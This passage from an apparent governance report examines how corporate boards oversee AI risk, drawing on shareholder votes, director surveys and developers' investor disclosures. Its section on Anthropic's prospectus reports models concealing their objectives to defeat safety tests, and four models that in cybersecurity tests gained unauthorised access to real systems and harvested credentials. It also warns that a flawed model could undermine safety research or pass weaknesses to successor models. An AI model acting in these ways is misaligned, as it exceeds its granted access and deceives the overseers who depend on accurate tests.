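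Founders' control does not fully explain the low support. Amazon has one vote per share, and its AI committee proposal still got only about 10%. In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, 49% of US investors wanted companies to write AI oversight into a charter or similar document, but at most 11.5% of the votes cast by Alphabet's outside shareholders supported a proposal to do so. The survey counted each investor once, whereas shareholder votes are counted by share, so a few very large fund managers can outweigh hundreds of smaller investors. Some Alphabet shareholders may also have thought the new risk committee was enough.

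### Proxy advisers and the SEC

Many investors follow or at least read proxy advisers' recommendations, so an adviser's policy can put more pressure on directors than a shareholder proposal does. Glass Lewis has had a policy on AI oversight since January 2025. Under this policy, as Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026* (2026) summarises it, companies that use or develop AI should have strong internal frameworks and clearly disclose how their boards oversee AI, and directors should keep learning or recruit colleagues with the right skills.

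Glass Lewis does not normally recommend voting against directors for poor oversight of AI, but it considers doing so once that oversight has caused material harm to shareholders. This policy may work for a series of ordinary failures, because directors at other companies can learn from the first one. It offers little protection against a catastrophe, which could come without smaller losses beforehand and would mostly harm people who own no shares. Glass Lewis also plans to stop issuing its standard recommendations in 2027 and help clients apply their own policies.

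ISS had no separate voting policy on AI in its 2025 US guidelines. It judged shareholder proposals case by case and could oppose directors for a serious failure to oversee any kind of risk, but again only after the failure had occurred.

Fewer shareholder proposals now reach a vote. In February 2025 SEC staff made it easier for companies to exclude proposals on social and environmental subjects. Companies still asked the staff to confirm that it would not object to an exclusion. In November 2025 the SEC stopped answering most of these requests for the 2026 season, leaving companies to decide for themselves and risk a lawsuit or bad publicity if they exclude a proposal.

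EY found that about 300 proposals went to a vote at S&P 500 companies in 2026, 18% fewer than in 2025 and 43% fewer than in 2024. EY does not break down the decline by subject. According to Wenger, technology proposals fell from 36 to 29 in 2025, but the number explicitly about companies' use of AI stayed at nine. Interest in AI therefore held up through the first round of SEC changes and may have held up through the second.

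The next obstacle is a rule that lets a company exclude a proposal on the same subject as a recent one that got too few votes. The threshold is 5% if shareholders had voted on the subject once and 15% if they had voted twice. The data proposal got 12.2% on its second vote, so Alphabet could exclude it in 2027, although *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* concludes that it can return then. The misinformation proposal also fell short of 15% after votes in 2024 and 2026, and the charter and water proposals both got less than 5%. Under the rule as it stood in the 2026 season, Alphabet could keep all four off its next ballot, including the one that more than a third of its outside votes may have supported.

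## What directors and executives report in surveys

Surveys can cover matters that companies don't have to disclose, such as whether managers tell the board enough about AI. Most directors surveyed think their boards need stronger AI skills, and most executives in one large survey reported that an AI incident had reached the top of their organisation within a year. But the full list of questions published in PwC's *2025 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2025) includes none about an AI catastrophe.

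Nearly all the people who answer these surveys work for companies that use AI but don't develop it. Very few companies develop AI, so the results contain almost no information about developers' boards.

### Time, information and skills

The accounting firm PwC has surveyed directors of US public companies for nearly 20 years. In its 2025 survey, 638 directors rated how much they agreed with several statements about AI.

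| Statement about the board | Very much | Somewhat | Not very much or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers give it enough information on how the company handles AI risks | 19% | 48% | 33% |
| It spends enough time understanding AI's impact on the company | 13% | 54% | 32% |
| It has the skills to oversee the company's AI strategy | 15% | 46% | 39% |
| It has an approach to overseeing AI, such as a reporting schedule or a committee | 17% | 36% | 47% |

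About two-thirds of directors were at least somewhat satisfied with what managers told them about AI risks, but only 53% thought their board had an approach to overseeing AI. So roughly one director in seven was satisfied with the information even though the board had no real system for getting it. These directors would be unlikely to notice if managers failed to pass on a warning.

In the same survey, 67% of directors agreed at least somewhat that their board spent enough time on AI, and 67% wanted it to spend more time on AI in the next year. At least about a third must have given both answers, so agreeing "somewhat" did not necessarily mean that a director was satisfied. The share who were satisfied is probably closer to the 13% who agreed "very much".

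Other surveys suggest that boards discuss AI irregularly. The consulting firm Protiviti surveyed 772 people for its annual study of boards and found that only 26% of directors discuss AI at every meeting (*Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, 2026). A board that meets seven times a year and discusses AI at every other meeting could go more than three months between discussions.

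Directors have become more critical of their colleagues' expertise. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% of about 600 directors chose AI as one of up to three skills their board most needed to strengthen. As in 2025, 55% thought at least one colleague should be replaced. Of those, 39% gave a lack of expertise as a reason, up from 21%. That is about 21% of all directors, compared with 12% a year earlier.

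Recruitment may not close the gap in boards' knowledge of AI. In 2026, 81% of directors rated fit with the board's culture as very important in their next board candidate, but only 27% said the same of specialised expertise, such as in AI or cybersecurity. In 2025, 16% said their board planned to add AI expertise within a year, less than half the share planning to add industry knowledge. In *Boards put AI investments at risk due to lack of knowledge*, Hodge (2026) summarises the 2026 results as showing that boards don't rate the information behind their AI strategy and that directors don't understand how the technology works.

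### What directors worry about

When PwC asked directors in 2026 which AI risks concerned them most, they could choose up to three:

- 69% chose cybersecurity, data privacy or intellectual property.
- 44% chose heavy investment without clear returns.
- 35% chose relying so much on AI's output that human judgement weakens.

The last of these could lead to a loss of human control if it went far enough, but directors who selected it were more likely thinking of staff who stop checking a chatbot's work.

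Boards expect keeping pace with AI and other new technology to be their biggest challenge, according to a survey by the accounting firm BDO, covered in *BDO 2026 Board Survey* (Jaeger, 2026). The insurance broker WTW's *Global Directors' and Officers' Survey Report 2026* (Ruiz, 2026) attributes the rise of AI risk on board agendas to errors, fraud and weak governance. Finance chiefs were most concerned about uncertain costs, transparency and managing risks, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026).

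Directors' top concern going into 2026 was economic volatility, according to a release from the National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), *Boards prioritize strategic execution, technology and people heading into 2026* (2025). More than 30% expected a recession that year. AI came up mainly as something that would change business models and the skills workers need.

### Questions nobody asked

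Surveys like PwC's 2025 questionnaire give directors little opportunity to report concern about extreme AI outcomes. PwC asked directors for their single top concern about AI at their own company, and 43% chose keeping pace with developments. None of the options mentioned mass death, loss of control or an upheaval across the economy. The closest option was job displacement, which about 1% chose, or roughly six of the 567 directors.

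At most 3% of directors picked "other concern", which was open to anyone whose main worry was a catastrophe. This limits how many ranked catastrophe first, but more may have considered it a serious risk. A retailer's director who thought an AI catastrophe had a 5% chance could still reasonably name cybersecurity as the company's top concern.

PwC also asked which crises companies had rehearsed in the past year. Among the directors who answered, 81% reported an exercise on a cybersecurity breach, 31% on an activist investor and 23% on the sudden loss of a chief executive. The answer options did not include AI. Directors would probably have reported an exercise on a failing AI agent or the sudden loss of an AI supplier as "other crisis event", which 5% chose. Some cybersecurity exercises may have included attackers who used AI.

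The high figure for cybersecurity suggests that directors will spend time on scenario exercises once they accept a danger as a normal part of business. A utility that already rehearses a cyberattack could run the same exercise with its own AI agent as the cause, with very little extra work.

Some surveys touched on economic transformation, but only through its effects on a company. PwC reported in 2025 that many technology and media boards, particularly in software, were considering the risk of obsolescence, asking whether their products and prices could survive as AI squeezed profit margins. Only 7% of directors in that year's survey chose rapid technological change as the outside factor most likely to impede their strategy over the next 12 months, while 24% chose regulatory uncertainty. A short period like this favours familiar problems, as it also does in risk registers.

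Boards may also divide the subject in a way that makes its scale harder to see. Deloitte's *Board governance of human capital in the age of AI* found that boards often oversee the workforce separately from changes in technology. One committee might then hear that AI agents are improving quickly and another that hiring has slowed, without either considering what would happen if AI could do most of the company's work.

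### Four in five executives report an escalated incident

The most detailed figures on escalation come from IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026). Censuswide polled 3,221 executives for IBM between 14 and 24 September 2026, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). They worked in the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (최, 2026, *AI 사고는 이사회까지 갔는데⋯거버넌스 바꾼 기업은 40%*).

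Of these executives, 80% reported that an AI-related incident had reached their board or C-suite (the chief executive and other top managers) in the past year. Incidents included failures of AI agents, exposed data, wrong decisions driven by AI and security breaches. They could therefore range from an agent attacking another company's systems to a chatbot giving a customer somebody else's address.

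The 80% is not the share of boards that heard about an incident, because all of the respondents were executives, and any incident known to a respondent in the C-suite had already reached the C-suite. The word "board" is also ambiguous. Large German companies have a management board of executives and a separate supervisory board that oversees them, so some respondents may have meant the management board.

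A single incident was also enough for a yes. In another IBM survey, published in June 2026, technology executives reported an average of 54 AI-related incidents per organisation over the previous year, according to the news site People Matters. If an organisation had 54 incidents and each had an independent 3% chance of reaching the top, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.97⁵⁴ ≈ 0.81.

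So IBM would have found roughly the same result even if about 97% of incidents had stopped lower down in the company. The 80% is therefore compatible with very poor escalation. The 97% is not an estimate of how many incidents were actually stopped, because the two surveys had different respondents and an average can hide large differences between companies. Executives also can't report warnings that never reached them, such as the one in the electricity company engineer's closed ticket.

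Among organisations where an incident reached the top, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. They make up 32% of all organisations surveyed. Another 48% had an escalated incident but did not report such a change, though Nordqvist points out that they may still have trained staff, changed software or relied on existing controls. That could be the right response to a minor data leak. If an agent had bypassed an approval step, one would hope for a new rule on what agents may do, but the 40% figure is not broken down by type of incident.

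### Responsibility on paper

Of the executives IBM surveyed, 98% said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. This is hard to reconcile with the proxy statements, in which only about half of the largest US companies disclosed any board oversight of AI. Companies in Europe and the Gulf may be ahead of US ones, and some boards do more than they disclose, but neither seems likely to explain such a large gap.

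In IBM's survey, 26% of respondents reported a dedicated board committee on AI. That figure is another reason for doubt, since even technology committees are rarer than that on S&P 500 boards. Some respondents were probably counting committees of managers.

Responsibility was much less clear once something had gone wrong. When IBM asked who was responsible for harmful outcomes from AI agents, only 17% named the chief information or technology officer, which was the most common answer. The third test for registering a risk requires a named owner with the authority to act. Many companies may have assigned AI risk in general to the board without deciding who would have to switch off an agent that was causing harm.

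IBM's answers bear on two of the other tests:

- **Rating.** Some 37% of executives had a formal estimate, reviewed by the board, of the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. This is more than a score on a heat map, but it still counts only the company's own losses.
- **Changing a decision.** When the business wants to deploy AI faster than its governance is ready for, 33% delay until it is ready, and 56% carry on within agreed risk limits. The second policy is reasonable if the limits are sound, but they are hardest to set for a failure that has never happened.

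Suppliers are a larger weakness. Fifty-four percent of the executives acknowledged gaps in their governance of AI used by vendors and partners. Only 21% monitored these risks continuously, and 13% required independent assurance or certification. TechRepublic's *Most EMEA Executives Don't Fully Understand Their AI Dependencies* (2026) describes a separate IBM study, in which about 90% of executives in Europe, the Middle East and Africa did not fully understand which AI vendors, models and infrastructure their organisations depended on. Nearly three-quarters thought switching their main AI provider would be difficult. A company in that position could not respond quickly if a widely used model had to be shut down.

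### What moved after 2022

Executives have become more positive about their boards in general. In the annual survey by PwC and The Conference Board, 41% rated their board's overall effectiveness "excellent" or "good" in 2025, up from 29% in both 2021 and 2022 (PwC, *Board effectiveness*, 2026). The question isn't about AI, so the rise does not show that boards have become better at overseeing it.

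PwC's survey let directors pick only one top AI concern in 2025 but up to three in 2026, and the wording also changed. The rise in the share naming cybersecurity, privacy and similar risks, from 19% to 69%, therefore does not mean that worry more than tripled. The share of directors using AI tools in their oversight role, for tasks such as research or preparing for meetings, rose from 35% to 40% between the two surveys, according to PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026), a guide for boards. That figure has little to do with whether directors oversee the company's AI.

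IBM's escalation figure has no obvious earlier equivalent. Its surveys with Censuswide in previous years covered other subjects. IBM (2023) asked 1,633 business decision makers about leadership and generative AI, and IBM (2025) asked 3,500 executives about productivity. Escalated incidents have very likely risen since 2022, given how many more companies use AI, but these surveys don't show by how much.

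### Who answers and who pays

Most of the sponsors sell something that would help with the problems they find. PwC and Protiviti advise companies on governance, WTW arranges insurance, and IBM sells AI technology and consulting. WTW found that many boards are not ready to insure AI risks. Protiviti found that companies whose boards regularly discuss AI earn better returns on it, though these boards may discuss AI more often because their companies' AI projects are going well.

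Firms' commercial interests affect which questions they ask, but don't make the answers false. In its guide for boards, PwC advises directors to challenge managers on whether the company is "moving bold enough and fast enough" with AI. A firm that helps companies adopt AI has much more reason to ask about skills and returns than about a catastrophe its services wouldn't prevent.

Directors who are interested in AI are also more likely to answer a survey about it. Suppose that only 15% of boards discuss AI at every meeting, and that their directors are twice as likely to respond as everyone else. The survey would then report

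(0.15 × 2) ÷ (0.15 × 2 + 0.85) ≈ 26%,

which happens to be Protiviti's figure. A larger sample would not remove this bias. It probably makes boards look more attentive than they are, although directors who are frustrated with their boards may also be keen to respond.

Surveys of executives have a different problem, because executives' views of a board depend on how much they see of it. In Corporate Compliance Insights' *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026), 17% of those who rarely deal with the board rated it excellent or good, compared with 41% overall. People who work with a board may understand it better, or may be less willing to criticise it. Engineers and safety staff usually deal with the board even less than these executives do, and none of these surveys included them.

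Cooley's *Board Effectiveness Requires Shared Accountability With Management* reports that 32% of executives in the same survey thought management should be more open with the board about risks and challenges. This was the most common suggestion for what managers could do better, and it is fairly credible, since executives gain nothing by saying that they and their colleagues hold information back.

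Long interviews would be better than a tick-box survey for studying how AI warnings reach the board. A researcher could ask a director to describe the last serious AI warning the board received, who brought it and what the board did next, then ask the same questions of the employee who first raised it. Such studies are usually small, and directors may refuse to discuss confidential meetings or remember their own actions too favorably. But comparing the two accounts would show what information was lost before the warning reached the board, which neither person could report alone.

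## What AI developers tell investors about catastrophe

Surveys contain almost nothing about AI developers' boards, but some developers have had to describe the dangers of their technology to investors. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned prospective investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta also train advanced models, but they seem to have left catastrophe out of their annual reports. The law and what each company's leaders had already said in public probably explain most of this difference, so it is poor evidence that one board takes the danger more seriously than another.

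### Anthropic's warnings

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is the prospectus for its first public sale of shares, which began trading on 19 November. Many of its risk factors, such as the loss of key staff or a shortage of computing power, could apply to any fast-growing technology company, but those about AI itself are much less common.

Anthropic wrote in its SEC filing that people "within our organization", as well as outside researchers and regulators, had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could threaten humanity without proper safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It said the danger would be greatest if someone misused, copied or weaponised such systems, or let them act with little supervision.

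**Autonomous harm.** Anthropic also warned that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It said this could result from goals that conflict with human intentions, mistakes in specifying a goal, or behaviour that protects the system itself.

Anthropic told investors that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give real help to someone trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It acknowledged that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have already bypassed them.

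*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behaviour. Anthropic said its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline as a result". This admission is serious because the company's safety framework depends on tests, and a model that hides a dangerous capability would never trigger the safeguards meant for it.

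Anthropic gave examples of its models misbehaving. Four models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

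Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing part of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine the work meant to detect it, or plant weaknesses in its successors. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a related warning that a flaw in one model could pass into the next and compound from version to version. Anthropic added that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred". If that happened, a board that had agreed to meet as soon as progress sped up would meet too late.

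**Insurance.** Anthropic tells investors that the harm from a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" (quoted in Nolan). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that insurers might also lack the relevant expertise. Anthropic would have to pay for any uninsured losses from its own resources. Mowshowitz's newsletter article *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion. That would cover about 1.3% of the cost of the $10 trillion disaster in the earlier example, and victims would bear nearly all the rest.

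### What Anthropic said it might do

Anthropic says it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if tests or monitoring show that a model needs more work. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic also warned investors that doing so could lose it customers and weaken its competitive position.

The company could probably afford a short delay. Mills put its computing commitments at $750 billion. If that were spread evenly over five years, 90 days of computing would cost about $37 billion, well within the company's cash. But some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and a missed payment could trigger defaults on other agreements, so a long pause would be much riskier.

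Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic also told investors that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. The first warning gives the board a reason to speed up development, and the second gives it a reason to slow down. Anthropic's description of what it "may" do doesn't commit it to any action or settle which concern would prevail.

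### Harm to the public as a cost to the company

Anthropic mentioned harm to people outside the company, including risks to humanity and the risk of AI concentrating wealth and power in ways that could destabilise relations between countries. But the risk factors quoted in the press usually end with the damage to Anthropic itself.

| What could happen | The consequence Anthropic described |
|---|---|
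| Its models develop too quickly for adequate safety measures | More safety incidents, action by regulators and damage to its reputation |
| Another developer's AI causes a serious incident | Damage to the industry's reputation, a public backlash and sweeping new rules |
| A flaw passes from one model to the next and nobody can easily find it | Less ability to release advanced and useful models |
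| Its own AI causes a severe incident | Legal liability, regulatory costs and a loss of customers' trust |

The first two come from *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). The third ends with a product delay, though an undetectable flaw spreading through ever more powerful models could do much greater harm. SEC rules require a company to explain how each risk affects it or its shares, so a lawyer would naturally end the sentence with the effect on the business.

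The sentence on existential risk gives neither a probability nor a timescale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly given figures of between 10% and 25%. Ortutay recalls that in September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet. An investor who read only the existential-risk passage would not learn that Amodei thought anything like this could happen so soon.

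Anthropic was bolder about the benefits. It told investors it believed AI would rapidly transform every sector of the economy, with a greater impact than industrialisation, electricity or the internet. That is almost exactly what this report means by transformative AI. But Anthropic described existential risk as "concerns" that people had raised.

### Length is a poor measure of danger

Mills compared the length of the risk sections in several technology companies' prospectuses. Anthropic's was the longest, at 69,800 words. Quantinuum, which builds quantum computers, came second with 50,400, and Facebook, now Meta, had 15,600 when it went public in 2012.

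Anthropic's risk disclosure is about four and a half times as long as Meta's, but only 38% longer than that of Quantinuum, whose products nobody expects to cause a catastrophe. Most of the length evidently comes from something other than catastrophic risk. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, said that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks before they go public.

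The sentence on existential risk is 61 words long, or about one word in every 1,100 of the 69,800-word risk section. This ratio understates Anthropic's attention to extreme dangers, since the passages on weapons, autonomy and concealment also concern them. Still, the section's length is little indication of how much it discusses any one risk.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

SpaceX merged with Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026, so its prospectus had to cover AI as well as rockets and satellites. Ortutay counted 38 pages of risk factors out of more than 250, or at most 15%. Anthropic devoted 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, or 28%.

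Musk said in 2024 that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance of AI annihilating humanity, so SpaceX's lawyers had much the same reason as Anthropic's to include a warning. Mills called Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes". If she is right, SpaceX's earlier prospectus did not go as far. But she was judging tone, and SpaceX's 38 pages could still contain a shorter or milder warning. The page count also doesn't show whose losses SpaceX considered, or whether it described a response.

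OpenAI gave a risk section to private investors in March 2026, during a funding round in which it had already announced $110 billion. CNBC saw the document and reported these main risks:

- OpenAI depends on Microsoft for much of its funding and computing power.
- A conflict involving Taiwan could cut off its supply of chips.
- It had about $665 billion of estimated computing commitments through 2030.
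- Musk and xAI had filed three lawsuits against it.
- ChatGPT users or their relatives had filed at least 14 lawsuits in California, blaming the product for mental illness that led to suicide, death or other injury.

CNBC's account mentions no warning about catastrophe and no probability for any of these risks. The closest thing to a response is OpenAI's statement that it was reviewing the injury cases in light of its existing safeguards and additional efforts. The document presents the suicides as litigation, though they are also a terrible harm to the public.

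A news story about a long document could easily leave out a paragraph on existential risk. Even if the document had no such paragraph, OpenAI's safety framework and its report to the OECD, both published well before March, show that the company was aware of the subject. An investor document can therefore omit a danger that the company tracks every day.

CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that OpenAI had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the SEC. Companies can keep a draft confidential until shortly before they start marketing the shares. In September OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026), so investors may have to wait until 2027 or later to read what OpenAI tells them about catastrophe in the prospectus.

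### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

In their annual reports for 2022, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta treated AI as an ordinary business problem. Alphabet warned that products using AI raise ethical, legal and technical challenges that could hurt its brands. Microsoft warned of flawed algorithms, biased data and controversy over the effects of AI on jobs and human rights. Meta wrote mainly about its investment in AI to recommend content and improve advertising.

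ChatGPT led the three companies to change which risks they listed, but the type of risk stayed the same. Their reports for 2024 covered false or harmful output, copyright, privacy, security and new regulation. The Maastricht researchers found no disclosure of dangerous capabilities at the ten largest US technology companies, which on any ordinary definition include these three.

The best evidence on the newest reports is The Motley Fool's search of those filed in 2026, which found that only Meta used a term such as "superintelligence". Meta has made building superintelligence a company goal, so the word alone does not amount to a warning. The search could have missed a passage about mass death or loss of control that used other words, but there is no sign that any of the three companies added one.

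| Document | Does it mention catastrophe? | Whose loss? | Probability | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Yes | Humanity's in a few passages, but mostly Anthropic's | None in the passage on existential risk | It may delay, restrict or withhold a model |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | Not in CNBC's account | OpenAI's | None in CNBC's account | None for catastrophe in CNBC's account |
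| Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, for 2022 | No | The company's, mainly through its reputation, costs or legal liability | None | None for catastrophe |
| Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, latest | Apparently not | Apparently the company's | Apparently none | Apparently none for catastrophe |

The companies were aware of the concern they omitted. In May 2023 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientist signed a one-sentence public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as did Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed such fears. Google, Microsoft and Meta all later published safety frameworks that cover severe harms, but what they told shareholders about catastrophe did not visibly change.

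These companies' lawyers could reasonably defend the omission. Each company earns most of its money from advertising or software, so AI models are a smaller part of what its investors are buying than they are at Anthropic. Leaving a risk out of an annual report also carries less legal risk than leaving it out of a prospectus. But a company's other business doesn't limit how many people its model could kill, and a lawsuit over a million deaths could threaten even Alphabet.

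### The dispute over Anthropic's warnings

Mills described the risk factors as the wildest in the history of public offerings, and Nolan made a similar claim, qualified with "perhaps". Neither searched old prospectuses systematically, but the claim is plausible because The Motley Fool found few companies warning of human-level or superhuman AI.

Mowshowitz drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same document. He objected that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated AI alignment mostly as a routine problem, and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In his view, Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company.

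He is right about the central sentence. From "Concerns have been raised", an investor learns that some people are worried, but not whether Anthropic's directors agree with them. A director who thought the chance of extinction was 25% and one who thought it was nil could both sign it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a parody written in September, had featured a board "Calamity Calibration Committee" and a statement that management considered the collapse of civilisation an acceptable cost. Anthropic's actual sentence contains no such judgement.

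His criticism is less fair to the other passages. The company itself says "there is a risk that such systems could" take harmful actions, and the unauthorised access during testing did happen. Few companies would volunteer that their product is learning to hide things from them. Mowshowitz and Mills can both be right, because a document can be franker than every earlier prospectus and still much milder than what the company's chief executive says in public.

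In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026), a dean at Tufts University, criticizes the prospectus for leaving out the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. He accepts that it covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents, but says it presents them as possible harms to Anthropic. He notes that the filing mentions over-reliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of human skills.

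Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement". It would explain, for example, who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time and authority to overrule it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti thinks the company's reports so far describe effort more than results.

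Chakravorti suggests using a register of 103 AI risks, which he built with the charity Oxfam from investigations, court cases and other records, to find what the prospectus omits. This is a good idea, though it might do little for catastrophic risk. His examples of people harmed include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined and a Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing content. A register that starts from recorded cases will have trouble covering a disaster that has not happened. The safety framework that SB 53 requires is closer to a public statement about catastrophe.

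The website The State of AI argues that the prospectus deserves more weight than Anthropic's earlier warnings. Anthropic used to risk little by talking about existential risk, and doing so even helped its brand by attracting customers and staff who cared about safety. But it could face a lawsuit over misleading statements in a prospectus. That legal risk is a fair reason to trust the factual statements, such as the account of the four models. It gives less support to the sentence about existential risk, because a statement that people have raised concerns would be true whatever Anthropic believed.

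Anthropic's warning about existential risk did not deter investors. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reported that the company raised $81.3 billion by offering 980 million shares at $83 each, and that the price closed 17% higher on the first day. This demand is not evidence that investors think the risk is small, because selling the shares would not save anyone from extinction, and an investor who put the chance of extinction at 20% could still profit in the other 80% of cases.

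### Why lawyers write long, general warnings

Investors can sue over even an honest omission from a prospectus, and the damages depend roughly on how far the shares have fallen below the offer price. If Anthropic's fell to $60, the maximum claim for the whole offering would be

980 million × ($83 − $60) ≈ $22.5 billion.

Writing a paragraph about an unlikely danger takes a lawyer only a few hours, so a lawyer will include it. Since 2020, the SEC has tried to discourage this by requiring a short summary whenever risk factors run past 15 pages, but a two-page summary is little extra work for a company that has already written 93 pages.

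Optimistic forecasts also need accompanying warnings, because the statutory safe harbour does not cover public offerings. Anthropic predicted an economic transformation greater than industrialisation, and publishing that without listing the ways it could go wrong would have been reckless.

The same lawyers have good legal reasons to avoid numbers. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a prospectus can still mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. If Anthropic had written that the chance of catastrophe was 10%, it would have needed to be ready to show how it reached the figure and what evidence weighed against it. Nobody has a reliable method for estimating that chance, and after any serious accident shareholders would ask why the figure wasn't higher.

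A firm promise is risky for a similar reason. If Anthropic told investors that it "will" withhold a model that fails a given test and then released one, the investors could cite the promise in a lawsuit. Victims might also use a frank description of the danger to show that the company had foreseen it. Chakravorti found that Anthropic had warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

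Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have left existential risk out of the prospectus, because Amodei, the chief executive, had spoken about it for years and put the danger at 25%. Investors could easily have complained if it had been omitted. A developer whose leaders had kept quiet would have had more freedom to leave it out, so a rule that relies on disclosure can reward companies for saying less in public.

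### Whether the board weighed the risk

We can learn more about directors from a prospectus than from an annual report. Directors can be personally liable for a misleading prospectus unless they made a reasonable investigation and had good grounds to believe it. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court refused to excuse a director who had joined the board shortly before the offering and relied on colleagues' assurances. Anthropic's directors therefore had a strong personal reason to read the warnings, or at least to question the people who wrote them.

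Reading a warning is still a long way from weighing the risk. Suppose that a developer's lawyers would include a passage on catastrophe 95% of the time if the board had debated the subject properly, and 90% of the time if it had not. Someone who thought the two equally likely beforehand should then raise the chance of a proper debate only to

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

The percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds whenever lawyers would write much the same disclosure either way. A company's silence about catastrophe is also weak evidence, as OpenAI's internal processes and the safety frameworks at Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta show.

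The specific passages are more informative. A lawyer could not have copied the account of the four models from a competitor's filing, so someone at Anthropic must have given the details to whoever drafted the prospectus. Directors who read the account would have been able to recognise the incident, which partly meets the fourth test for registering a risk. The passages on existential risk pass the first test because they still describe the extreme outcome. They give no rating, and the parts quoted in the press name no owner for the risk. Whether they pass the fifth test, that the risk can change a decision, depends on the word "may".

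The risk factors show that counsel listed catastrophe as a risk and that the directors had reason to read the list, but not that the board weighed the danger against the revenue from a new model or decided how much danger to accept. Board minutes, a recorded vote or a delayed release would be far better evidence of either.

Anthropic's first annual report is due by the end of March 2027. Companies usually carry the risk factors from a prospectus into their first annual report with few changes, so keeping the passages on catastrophe would show little about the board's views. If Anthropic cut them once new statements no longer carried the stricter liability of a public offering, that would suggest its lawyers had wanted them more than its board did.

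## OpenAI's board and its power to stop a release

Outsiders know more about OpenAI's board than about most AI developers' boards, thanks to a lawsuit, two agreements with state officials and former insiders, though the company's draft prospectus is confidential. In 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive and lost the dispute that followed. A committee of directors has since gained the power to halt a release, and its chair has testified that the committee formally asked for delays twice. There is no public account of which models it delayed, for how long or why.

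### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business. The nonprofit's six directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work as well as people) benefits humanity. On 17 November the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

Altman later testified that the directors gave him no further explanation (Field and Lopatto, 2026). He told them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and they replied that it was too late to stop it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

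The board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but it lacked support from staff and investors and had given them very little reason to take its side. That power is hard to use if nearly everyone who builds the product can follow him to another company.

An outside law firm, WilmerHale, reviewed Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The review found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. It also concluded that Altman's conduct had not required the board to remove him.

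### What the directors had not heard

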